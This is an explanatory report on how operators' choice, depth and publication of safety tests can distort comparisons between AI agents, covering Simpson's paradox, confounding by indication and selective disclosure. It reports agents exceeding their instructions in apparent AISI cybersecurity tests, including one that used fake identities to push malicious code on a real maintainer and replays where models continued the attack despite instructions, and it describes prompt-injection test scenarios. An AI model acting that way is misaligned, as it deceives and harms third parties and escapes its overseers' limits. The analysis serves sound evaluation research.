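# Non-random assignment of safety tests when comparing AI agents

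## How the choice of tests can reverse a safety comparison

An AI agent is an AI model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, handles retries, and lets it carry out tasks over many steps. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can read an inbox, edit files, run code and pay for things, often with nobody watching each step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues thirty widely used agents. To qualify, a system had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, write to a computer and handle loosely specified goals. Almost all of the thirty run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so two rival agents may well share a model and differ only in their harness.

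An agent's operator is the organisation that builds or runs it. Before release, and sometimes after, the operator puts the agent through safety tests, which are staged situations in which the agent could do something harmful. In a typical test, the agent gets an ordinary chore, such as sorting email, and one of the emails contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The agent fails if it sends the files. The failure rate is the share of test runs in which the agent does the unsafe thing (researchers who study deliberate attacks usually call it the attack success rate). People use failure rates to support comparative safety claims, which are statements that one agent is safer than another in some specified respect.

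Operators usually choose their tests rather than selecting them at random. One agent can therefore have a higher failure rate than another because it is less safe or because its tests were harder. The difference in tests can be large enough to give the safer agent the higher failure rate.

### What an operator chooses

Three decisions lie behind a published failure rate: which tests to run, how hard to push in each, and which results to publish.

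In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) counted 40 benchmarks (standard sets of tests) for unsafe agent behaviour, covering dangers from planted instructions to covert sabotage. Results vary widely between benchmarks. On ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools, the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. On OpenAgentSafety, where agents use real tools in sealed-off computers, agents behaved unsafely in 50–86% of the tasks where they had the opportunity, even when the user asked for nothing wrong. Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to realism. But ToolEmu dates from 2024 and OpenAgentSafety from 2026, so different agents were tested on each. As in any comparison where agents take different tests, the difference could come from the agents as well as the tests.

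Attack success rates depend on the test settings. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a study of coding agents whose actions have physical consequences, reports that attacks on one model, GPT-6-Astra, succeeded in 72% of episodes at low reasoning effort, 75% at medium and 94% at high. The number of attempts also matters. If each attack has a 5% chance of working, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty works is 64%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that scores ten models from public evidence, therefore reports single-attempt and many-attempt robustness separately, and its ranking of the models depends on the indicator used. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues liken such mismatches to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. They find that comparisons of attack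 success rates quite often do the equivalent, though no reasonable medical study would.

The rule for counting a failure is also a test setting, and changing it can greatly change the measured failure rate. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) gave 13 open language models, without tools, the prompts from five benchmarks of harmful requests. They then scored the responses to each benchmark's prompts with all five benchmarks' scorers. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marked 97% of the responses to its own prompts unsafe. JailbreakBench's scorer, which counts a response as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful detail, marked about 12% of the same responses unsafe.

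The last step is publication. Staufer and colleagues found no public internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents they studied, and only four agents had a system card (a developer's safety report) that covered the agent as well as the model inside it. Withholding results because of what they show is called selective disclosure, and it biases comparisons even when the tests are well matched. The discussion below assumes that operators publish everything and push their agents equally hard in testing, so that only the selection of tests differs.

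### The test run as the unit, the agent as the treatment

Test difficulty is then a confounder, meaning it affects both which agent gets a test and how likely the test is to end in failure. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) provides terms for describing the comparison without this confounding. The paper is about causation in general and uses schoolchildren and light switches as examples, so applying it to AI agents is this report's own argument.

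In Holland's terms, a unit is whatever a treatment acts on, such as a patient in a drug trial. When two agents are compared, the unit is a test run, meaning a particular test on a particular occasion, and the treatment is the agent. Somebody decides whether agent A or agent B takes each run. Every run has two potential outcomes, one if A takes it and one if B does, and the effect of using A instead of B on that run is the difference between them. Ordinarily an observer sees only one of the two outcomes, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

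Averages offer a way round it. If a coin decides which agent takes each run, then A's runs and B's runs are alike apart from chance, and the gap between the two failure rates estimates the average effect. If an operator decides, the gap has another ingredient. In the simple case where the difference between A and B is the same on every run, Holland's algebra comes to this:

raw gap = true effect + (B's failure rate on A's tests − B's failure rate on B's tests)

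The bracketed term is the bias, which is how much worse B would have looked if it had faced the tests given to A. It does not depend on A's behaviour.

One can also treat the agent as the unit and the test as the treatment, to find out how a test or setting affects an agent's behaviour. The reasoning-effort result for GPT-6-Astra is of this type, since the model stays fixed while the setting changes. So is the running example in Chouldechova and colleagues, in which two attack methods succeed 65% and 40% of the time against a single system and a researcher wants to know whether one is really superior. An engineer deciding how much reasoning to allow needs this framing, but a buyer choosing between two agents doesn't, because knowing that a harsher test raises every agent's failure rate doesn't show which agent's rate is lower on equal terms. Confounding can arise here too, for instance if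 operators give the harsh test mainly to agents they already suspect of being dangerous.

Both framings differ from the trials in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which measure what AI does for its users. In those trials, people are the units and access to an AI system is the treatment.

An evaluator can usually run agent A on a test, restore the test environment to its starting state, and run agent B on the same test, whereas a surgeon can't operate on a patient, observe the result, and then go back and withhold the operation. Holland describes two assumptions that make such a sequence informative. Temporal stability means that the response doesn't depend on when the exposure happens. Causal transience means that the earlier exposure and measurement don't affect the later result. He says that these assumptions often hold for physical devices,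 and they are at least as plausible for fixed versions of software in a clean environment. They can fail if A's run leaves behind files that B then finds, if a company updates its model between the two runs without changing the name, or if the test has leaked into the later agent's training data. Agents also behave somewhat randomly, so the evaluator has to repeat each test with both agents and compare their failure rates.

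Statisticians who work on AI testing already use this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that test questions have a global identity, meaning that anyone can put the same question to any model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question when they have taken the same test. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so taking the difference on each question cancels much of the variation between questions. Both papers are mainly concerned with precision, but pairing also removes confounding by difficulty, because both agents face identical tests.

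The missing half of the test results in a comparison between agents can often be obtained, and the obstacle is usually cost or permission. B's operator may not have A's tests, or may not want to run them.

### A worked example

Suppose safety tests are either easy or hard. Agent A fails 2% of easy tests and 20% of hard ones, while Agent B fails 4% and 30%, so A is safer on both kinds. Now suppose A's operator runs mostly hard tests, B's operator runs mostly easy ones, and each publishes a single overall failure rate.

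| | Easy tests | Failures | Hard tests | Failures | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 160 (20%) | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) |
| Agent B | 900 | 36 (4%) | 100 | 30 (30%) | 66 of 1,000 (6.6%) |

B is not safer than A on either the easy tests or the hard tests, which are the only two kinds. But a reader who sees only the last column will conclude that B is much safer, because its failure rate there is well under half of A's.

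Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. A relation that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In a standard medical example comparing two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery did better on small stones (93% success against 87%) and on large stones (73% against 69%), but worse overall (78% against 83%), because doctors sent most of the large stones to surgery. Like surgery, Agent A has a worse average because it got the difficult cases.

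Comparing both agents on the same mix of easy and hard tests removes the reversal, and this can be done by reweighting the existing results. The two operators together ran 1,100 easy tests and 900 hard ones, a mix of 55% easy and 45% hard. On that mix, A's failure rate would be 0.55 × 2% + 0.45 × 20% = 10.1%, and B's would be 0.55 × 4% + 0.45 × 30% = 15.7%. A's failure rate was 9.8 points higher than B's before the reweighting and is 5.6 points lower after it.

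Demographers have done this sort of arithmetic for a long time, because a town full of pensioners has a high death rate however healthy its climate. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published an identity that splits the difference between two overall rates exactly in two. Write $p_k$ and $q_k$ for the shares of tests of kind $k$ in A's mix and B's mix, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ for the two agents' failure rates on that kind. Then

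$$R_A - R_B = \sum_k \frac{p_k+q_k}{2}\,(a_k-b_k) \;+\; \sum_k (p_k-q_k)\,\frac{a_k+b_k}{2}$$

On the left is the raw gap. The first sum is the difference between the agents on a common test mix, here the average of their two mixes (the same as the pooled mix in this case, because each agent took 1,000 tests). The second sum is the test-mix term, the part of the gap that exists only because the operators chose different tests. In numbers:

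- Difference on the common mix: 0.55 × (2 − 4) + 0.45 × (20 − 30) = −5.6 points.
- Test-mix term: (0.2 − 0.9) × 3 + (0.8 − 0.1) × 25 = +15.4 points.
- Raw gap: −5.6 + 15.4 = +9.8 points.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for this kind of calculation, extends the method to any number of factors and populations. It also warns against confusing decomposition with regression. Race might help explain who is poor in a given year, but a change in racial composition might account for little of the change in the poverty rate between two years. Similarly, the test-mix term for two agents can be nonzero only if the tests differ in difficulty and the agents took different shares of the hard ones. Even if hard tests predict failure very strongly, the term is zero when both agents took the same share of them.

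The comparison can reverse even when the shares of hard tests differ by less than 80% against 10%. If B's mix stays the same, A's overall rate exceeds B's 6.6% once hard tests make up more than about 26% of A's total. An operator that is only moderately more demanding than its rival can therefore lose a comparison it should win.

Running more tests with the same mixes would not fix this. With 1,000 runs per agent, the 95% confidence interval for the raw gap runs from about 7 to 12.5 points. With 100,000 runs per agent, it narrows to between 9.5 and 10.1. It narrows around 9.8, which is the correct difference between the two operators' overall rates but gives the wrong answer about which agent is safer. The larger study is in a way worse, because it looks more authoritative. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* divides the noise in a test score into prediction variance, from randomness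 in a model's answers, and data variance, from the particular questions in the set. Repeated runs on the same questions shrink only the prediction variance. The difference caused by the test mixes is neither kind of variance. Chouldechova and colleagues make a general point about attack success rates, which is that confidence intervals and significance tests deal with sampling variation, whereas the main trouble with many comparisons is that the two rates estimate different things.

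Agents A and B are invented, but studies of real AI systems show that averages can hide large differences between kinds of test. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared five models, each trained on mathematics problems of one difficulty level. Their average scores were nearly identical, but models trained on hard problems coped with easy ones, while models trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 language-model benchmarks and found that where performance was uneven across topics, trimming the over-represented topics changed the overall scores substantially. Closer to safety, *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The aggregate results showed no such harm, but when ambiguous contexts were separated from clear ones, results in the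 ambiguous contexts deteriorated significantly for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. In each of these studies, the models took the same tests. A reversal also requires the agents to receive different proportions of each kind of test, which depends on their operators.

### Which common mix?

The figure of −5.6 points came from the pooled mix, and there was nothing sacred about the pooled mix. Other choices give other answers:

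| Common mix | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | A minus B | Test-mix term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's own (10% hard) | 3.8% | 6.6% | −2.8 | +12.6 |
| Pooled (45% hard) | 10.1% | 15.7% | −5.6 | +15.4 |
| A's own (80% hard) | 16.4% | 24.8% | −8.4 | +18.2 |

Each row adds up to the same raw gap of +9.8 points. The bottom row corresponds to Holland's bracket, the difference of 18.2 points between the 24.8% of A's tests that B would fail and the 6.6% of its own tests that it fails. A's lead over B is 2 points on easy tests and 10 on hard ones, and A's mix has a larger share of hard tests, so A's advantage is three times as large on A's mix as on B's.

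The pooled mix also depends on how many tests each operator happened to run. If B's operator ran ten times as many tests in the same proportions, the pooled mix would shift to about 16% hard, and A's advantage would shrink from 5.6 points to 3.3, even though neither agent had changed. It would be better to choose the mix deliberately. Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to state a threat model first, including a distribution over the harmful goals that matter, and to treat the failure rate as an estimate for that distribution. A company that wants to know how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary office use should weight the tests to resemble that use, which probably means few hard ones. A company that expects determined attackers should give hard tests more weight. The two companies can correctly report different gaps between the same two agents.

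A is safer than B on both easy and hard tests, so it comes out safer under every common mix of the two. But if B failed 15% of hard tests instead of 30%, B would be safer on hard tests, and A would be safer overall only if hard tests made up less than two-sevenths of the common mix. No statistical method could then determine which agent is safer overall until someone decided what the mix should be.

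Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the four rankings (Kendall's W was 0.10, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical orders). GPT-5.4 scored 0.04 on AgentHarm, which tests compliance with harmful requests, and 1.00 on AgentDojo, which tests resistance to planted instructions. Grok 4.20 scored 0.74 and 0.40. Higher is less safe on both benchmarks. If we treat the scores as failure rates and combine the two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 looks safer when AgentHarm makes up more than about 46% of the mix, and Grok 4.20 looks safer below that. Giving the benchmarks equal weight therefore favours GPT-5.4, while pooling the runs as they stand, 50 from AgentHarm and 250 from AgentDojo, favours Grok 4.20 by a wide margin. Confounding does not explain this reversal, because every model faced the same tests.

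The AgentDojo scores need checking, however. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all score 1.00 on AgentDojo and 0.00 on InjecAgent, which tests the same broad type of attack. Li and colleagues explain the 1.00 by saying that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones, but this fits badly with the 0.00 on InjecAgent. They also point out that the rankings agree across AgentDojo's separate workspaces, but the rankings would agree just as well if the scale were reversed. In that case, Grok 4.20 would be the less safe of the pair on all four benchmarks, and the swap would disappear.

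Crossovers also occur elsewhere. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5% of pairs of language models changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports, though these test knowledge, not safety. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's safety experiment, the models at the two ends of the ranking barely moved, and Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest of the 13 under every combination of prompts and scorer. Models in the middle moved more, and one fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine places. Some of that movement came from the scorers, which seemed to matter somewhat more than the prompts. Almost any sensible common mix of tests will therefore probably give the same order for two agents at opposite ends of the scale, but the choice of mix may well decide the order of two agents of middling safety. Buyers most need the comparison in close contests like these.

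## Hard tests given to agents suspected of danger

Operators and outside evaluators often give an agent hard tests because they already suspect it is dangerous. A high failure rate may then reflect the agent's danger, the difficulty of the tests, or both. Epidemiologists have argued for decades about the same problem in medicine, which they call confounding by indication. An indication is a doctor's reason for giving a treatment, and the bias arises when that reason also predicts how the patient will fare.

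### Fenoterol and asthma deaths in New Zealand

New Zealand had an epidemic of asthma deaths in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and some researchers suspected fenoterol, an inhaled drug that opens the airways. One study looked at 112 people aged 5 to 45 who died of asthma between 1981 and 1987, all within a year of a hospital stay for it. The researchers compared them with two groups, of 427 and 448 patients of similar age, who had also been in hospital with asthma. They reported that the odds of a fenoterol prescription were about twice as high among those who died (odds ratio 2.11, 95% confidence interval 1.37 to 3.23). According to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, the epidemiologist Neil Pearce told an American drug advisory committee that three New Zealand studies had all found about twice the risk.

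Critics replied that doctors may have prescribed fenoterol more often to patients whose asthma was already severe. Severity alone could produce a figure of that size. Suppose a fifth of patients have severe asthma and die at ten times the rate of the rest. If doctors give a harmless inhaler to 60% of the severe patients and 25% of the others, its users will die at about 2.1 times the rate of non-users.

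That arithmetic covers all asthma patients, though. The New Zealand researchers had picked controls who were ill enough to need a hospital, which should have removed much of the difference in severity. A later Japanese paper, *A Case-control Study of Asthma Death and Life-threatening Attack*, reports that some investigators found no association once they had controlled for severity, while others found that it stayed about as strong after they adjusted for markers of severity. According to *Clinical complexity and epidemiologic uncertainty in case-control research*, by Horwitz, Spitzer and colleagues, critics of two of the early studies objected to the choice of controls, the use of different methods for finding out what cases and controls had taken, and inadequate adjustment for severity.

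A project in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan studied the question using records on 12,301 users of asthma drugs. *A cohort analysis of excess mortality in asthma* reported that 9.6 in every 10,000 died of asthma each year. The rate varied with the use of fenoterol, albuterol (a similar inhaler) and steroid tablets, and with the number of recent hospital stays, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the drugs from those of the illness. *Is the association between inhaled beta-agonist use and life-threatening asthma* added clinical details from the patients' doctors. Patients who had lost consciousness or had a seizure during an earlier attack had 10.2 times the odds of a fatal or near-fatal one. This association is much stronger than the one between fenoterol and death, and adjusting for prescriptions and hospital stays would only partly account for it.

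Newer drug research has the same problem, often called channelling bias. *Cardiovascular events and all‐cause mortality in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* reports an association between death and olodaterol, another inhaled drug. Patients who took olodaterol seem to have been sicker to begin with. Alternative analyses lowered the estimated rate ratio by about 25%, but the Danish registers lacked data on smoking and lung function, so nobody could tell how much of the remaining association was also due to confounding.

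### Suspicion as the indication

The argument extends to AI by analogy, with prior suspicion as the indication, the demanding test as the drug, and a discovered failure as the outcome. The suspicion might come from a high score on a capability test, an earlier incident, or an evaluator's hunch about a new model. Any of these could predict failure regardless of the test, just as severe asthma predicts death regardless of the inhaler.

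The analogy holds, except that a buyer comparing agents wants to know about the counterpart of the patients, not of the drug. In the fenoterol dispute, everybody wanted to know about the drug, and researchers risked blaming it for the severity of the patients' illness. In the buyer's comparison, the agents correspond to the patients and the tests to the drug. Hard tests certainly affect the results, since evaluators write them to expose failures that easy tests miss. The likely mistake is therefore to blame an agent for the difficulty of its tests.

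### Tiered testing

Some testing schemes create this pattern by design. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in October 2025, proposes that every general-purpose model first take fairly cheap capability tests, plus quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that stay below a capability threshold and raise no red flags would generally skip the rest. Models above the threshold, and any model intended for a high-risk domain such as medical diagnosis, would go on to expensive tests for specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The study gives its author's opinion, not the Commission's.

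In a February 2026 paper in *Science*, staff of the Joint Research Centre and the EU's AI Office, writing in a personal capacity, adapted the three steps of proportionality in EU law to AI evaluations. According to the Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026), an evaluation is suitable if it gives enough information about a specific risk, and necessary if no less burdensome evaluation would give comparable information. The last step, balancing, weighs the information against the burden.

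AI companies have adopted similar rules. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment for any model notably more capable than the last one to receive such an assessment. The policy defined "notably more capable" as either a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky domains, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 starts with automated evaluations, and scores above a set level can lead to slower, more expensive studies called deep dives.

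The final version of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, reduces testing for models that appear less dangerous, rather than adding tests for models suspected of danger. To qualify as "similarly safe or safer" with respect to a particular risk, a model must, among other conditions, score no higher than an accepted reference model on lightweight benchmarks. Its provider can then forgo independent external evaluation for that risk. Providers that use this label will therefore produce less of the evidence needed to check the safety comparison it implies.

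Reserving the hardest tests for agents suspected of danger makes sense if the aim is to catch dangerous agents. Thorough tests take money, computing power and scarce experts, and time spent on an agent that can barely browse the web can't be spent on one that might hack a bank. Hard tests also carry risks. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report*, an agent AISI was testing in July 2026 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off some of its safeguards. Few people would want to repeat such conditions for every minor model only to complete a comparison.

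The drawback is that nobody learns how the exempt agents behave on hard tests. The shared first tier doesn't show this, because it mostly measures capability. Vanschoren accepts that a model with unremarkable general scores may still have dangerous tendencies, so the first tier includes the checks for manipulation and loss of control. An agent could pass those checks and still be reckless with, say, other people's passwords, yet have no recorded failures of that kind because it had never taken a test for them.

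Giving a hard test to a model that is probably harmless would provide a baseline for every more suspect model that takes the same test. A proportionality assessment could count this benefit. If evaluators count only what the test reveals about the model being tested, testing such a model looks wasteful.

### Exaggerated gaps and reversed rankings

Suppose a suspected agent S takes only hard tests and a trusted agent T takes only easy ones. Holland's algebra shows that the published gap between their failure rates is the true difference on hard tests plus a bias. The bias is how much more often T would have failed on the hard tests than it did on the easy ones.

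Suppose T fails 3% of easy tests and would fail 20% of hard ones. If S fails 30% of hard tests, it is more dangerous than T on those tests by 10 percentage points, but the published gap is 27 points. If S fails 12% of hard tests, it is 8 points safer than T on them but looks 9 points worse. In general, the ranking reverses when the suspected agent fails hard tests less often than the trusted agent would, but more often than the trusted agent fails easy ones, as happened with agents A and B above.

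Giving harder tests to suspected agents exaggerates a true gap when the suspicion is well founded, and can reverse a ranking when the suspicion is based on something other than danger. Capability is usually what triggers the harder tests, so it matters whether more capable agents behave worse. After the July incident, AISI tested eight models on the same 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 0% for GPT-5.5, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI's successive models got worse. If only the later models had crossed a threshold for hard tests, the published gap would have exaggerated a real difference.

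Anthropic's models follow a different pattern. The rate rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then dropped to 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. An evaluator who kept the hard tests for the newest and most capable models would have given them to some of the best-behaved ones. (The newer models also suspected more often that they were in a test of their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not credit the whole improvement to better alignment.)

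### Search effort

Suspected agents usually get more tests as well as harder ones. If an agent fails each attempt independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For an agent that fails 0.1% of the time, this chance is 9.5% with 100 attempts and 99.3% with 5,000.

| Failure chance per attempt | Attempts | Chance of finding at least one failure |
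|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 99.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 4.9% | 100 | 99.3% |

An agent that fails ten times as often but is tested with only 100 attempts is therefore less likely to have a known failure than the agent tested with 5,000. To be equally likely to be caught, it would have to fail almost 50 times as often. Treating attempts as independent overstates the chance of finding a failure when testers repeat a scenario, since repeats are less likely to reveal one than new scenarios are. It understates that chance when the attackers are human, because they learn from each attempt.

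Testing an agent more times does not by itself bias its failure rate, since five failures in 5,000 attempts is still 0.1%. It does bias comparisons that use the number of failures, or that ask only whether anyone has ever got the agent to do something terrible. A record with no failures is also stronger evidence of a low failure rate when it covers more attempts. At 95% confidence, no failures in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 3%, while no failures in 5,000 attempts lowers that limit to 0.06%.

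Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that six of the eight models in AISI's simulated challenges sometimes tried to deliver malicious code. One of the six, Mythos 5.1, did so in one of 300 runs (0.3%). If that was its true rate, 100 runs would have produced no cases about 72% of the time, and the reported count would have been five models instead of six. Opus 5.5 had no cases in 300 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 1%, so the results can't establish that it is any safer than Mythos 5.1 on these challenges.

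In the original incident, the amount of testing was even less equal. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of seven models, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mythos 5 had 43 of those runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35, while the other five models averaged about nine each. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, or 3% of its runs. Unequal testing doesn't explain why Mythos 5 looks worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. The clean records of the other five are much weaker evidence that they are less prone to this behaviour than Mythos 5. A model as prone to it as Mythos 5 would get through nine runs without an incident about 12% of the time.

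The length of a run also matters, because an agent whose run ends early has no chance to misbehave later. Opus 4.8 reached its context limit (the most text it could hold) before the end of the simulation in 153 of 200 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues think its 8% rate might have been higher in longer runs.

The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly a company searches the transcripts after testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models breaking into real outside systems. A fourth case was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, though most of the added transcripts were probably less likely to contain break-ins. A company that had never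 searched would have had no incidents to disclose, and would have appeared safer than Anthropic in a table of known incidents.

### When each result decides the next test

Evaluators seldom fix the whole list of tests in advance. They follow up on whatever looks odd, which is sensible but can turn a chance result into a lasting difference. Suppose two identical agents each fail 10% of easy tests and 40% of hard ones. Each starts with one easy test. An agent that fails it gets 20 hard tests, and an agent that passes gets 20 more easy ones. There is an 18% chance that one agent fails the first test and the other passes. In that case, the agent that failed will average 9 failures in 21 tests and the other will average 2, so one will look more than four times as dangerous as the other even though they are identical.

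Stopping rules can bias results even when every test is equally hard. Suppose an agent fails 20% of all tests. If evaluators run one test and add a second only after a failure, the agent's reported failure rate averages 12%, because the second test often lowers the rate from 100% to 50%, while an agent that passes the first test keeps a rate of 0%. If they add the second test only after a pass, the average is 28%. Pooling all failures and tests across many such agents would bring the figure back to 20%, but a buyer looks at one agent's rate at a time.

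Stopping rules that depend on precision are usually less harmful than those that depend on whether the agent failed. AISI's optstop tool, for example, keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where estimates are precise or stable enough. Any such rule needs special care when failures are rare. If an agent has passed every test so far, the simplest formula for the standard error gives zero, so a rule that used it would stop testing before the agent's failures had shown up.

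Schools and examination boards also use tests in which each answer determines the next question. Unlike a raw failure rate, their scoring adjusts for question difficulty, using the item response models described in a later section.

### Scenarios taken from one agent's failures

When an agent fails in an interesting way, researchers save the scenario and run it on other agents to see whether they fail the same way. A collection of such scenarios is biased against the agent that originally failed them.

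Suppose that, out of 1,000 scenarios, two agents each reliably fail 100, but they have only 30 failures in common. If researchers build a test from the first agent's 100 failures, the first agent fails every scenario and the second fails 30%. A test built from the second agent's failures gives the opposite result, even though both agents have the same failure rate on the full 1,000.

Chance adds to this bias. Some scenarios get into the collection only because the first agent happened to fail them once, and it might pass on a second try. Running that agent again, instead of counting its original failures, removes this part of the bias but not the part that comes from the agent's particular weaknesses.

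AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra gives an idea of how much the choice of scenarios can affect results. In early testing, researchers picked the ten scenarios that most often led the model to exceed its instructions. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, report that it tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs on those ten (52%), compared with 29% over all samples. They used the ten mainly to study GPT-6 Astra itself. When they added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. That comparison is fair because both versions used the same scenarios and the same model, but comparing GPT-6 Astra with a rival on those ten would have been unfair. The researchers selected another set of scenarios for high rates of misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, and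 Souly and colleagues warn readers not to compare rates from that set with those from the main set.

Even the full set of 100 scenarios is somewhat tilted against Mythos 5. AISI aimed it at situations like the July incident, in which Mythos 5 was responsible for nearly all the misconduct, so it is not very surprising that Mythos 5 came out worst. Still, a gap between 60% and 1% would be hard to explain by the choice of scenarios alone, because an automated process wrote them and they covered a range of situations.

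The replays of the incident itself start from one agent's own history. AISI (2026) summarises them in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Järviniemi and colleagues give the details. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their past work into a summary and continue from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced language that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They also added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Ten models, including Mythos 5, then continued from the edited summary, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of their actions.

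In the replays, six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack, even in circumstances where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5. The behaviour is therefore not peculiar to Mythos 5. The replays are also good evidence of how the clarifications affect a given model, because the researchers varied only the clarifications. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run even with all 16 clarifications, and in 3 of 25 runs after the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack.

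The replays can't measure how often another model would have reached that position without help. A model that resumes from the summary starts with a plan and some groundwork that it might never have begun itself. Across the ten models, 42% of the replays continued the attack, whereas agents in the original evaluation took unsanctioned actions in only 10 of 122 runs. The two figures count different things, but they presumably differ largely because every replay starts at a point that few ordinary runs reach.

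The replays also don't show which model is safest. Opus 5.5's good record may partly reflect its suspicion that it was in an alignment test, and the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis because it often treated its surroundings as simulated. Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol may also have weaknesses that replaying a Mythos 5 transcript wouldn't reveal. To find out, researchers would also have to restart Mythos 5 from the points where the other models behaved worst.

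## Tests chosen or published because the results look good

An operator can lower its published failure rate without making its agent safer, either by choosing easy tests or by withholding bad results. Choosing easy tests causes confounding by difficulty, as with agents A and B. Reweighting could correct that comparison because every failure on every kind of test was reported. Withholding bad results selects on the outcome, which makes the failure rate too low within each kind of test, so reweighting can't correct it.

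Suppose B's operator runs ten batches of 100 easy tests and ten batches of 100 hard ones, then publishes only the batch of each kind with the fewest failures. B's true failure rates are 4% on easy tests and 30% on hard ones, but the published rates will average about 1.3% and 23%. B's overall failure rate on the pooled mix is then about 11% instead of 15.7%, and A's lead shrinks from 5.6 points to about 1. The operator has labelled every published test with its correct difficulty, so further adjustment for difficulty can't correct the error.

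Some choices made in advance are also hard to correct for. An operator may pick tests that most agents fail but its own agent handles well, perhaps because that agent was trained on similar tests. A correction based on average difficulty would then give the agent too much credit.

An easy version of a test can also hide a difference between models altogether. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which a high score suggests that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On a harder version, which asks for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. No adjustment could have recovered that gap from two scores of 59%. The test's developer recommended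 the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report, so the choice isn't evidence that OpenAI was trying to hide anything.

### Picking the best of several scores

Suppose a company tests $n$ equally good versions of a model, and each score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. The highest score will exceed the true value, on average, by this many standard deviations of the noise:

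$$E_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{\,n-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability of a value below $x$. Any of the $n$ versions can have the top score $x$, and the other $n-1$ must all score lower.

| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

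With ten versions, the best score is above the true value 99.9% of the time. The first few versions provide most of the advantage, and going from ten to 50 adds less than going from one to ten.

Only noise that differs between versions matters. If all the versions answer the same questions, an easy set raises all their scores and gives the winner no extra advantage. A correlation of 0.75 between the versions' scores halves the figures in the table.

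### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

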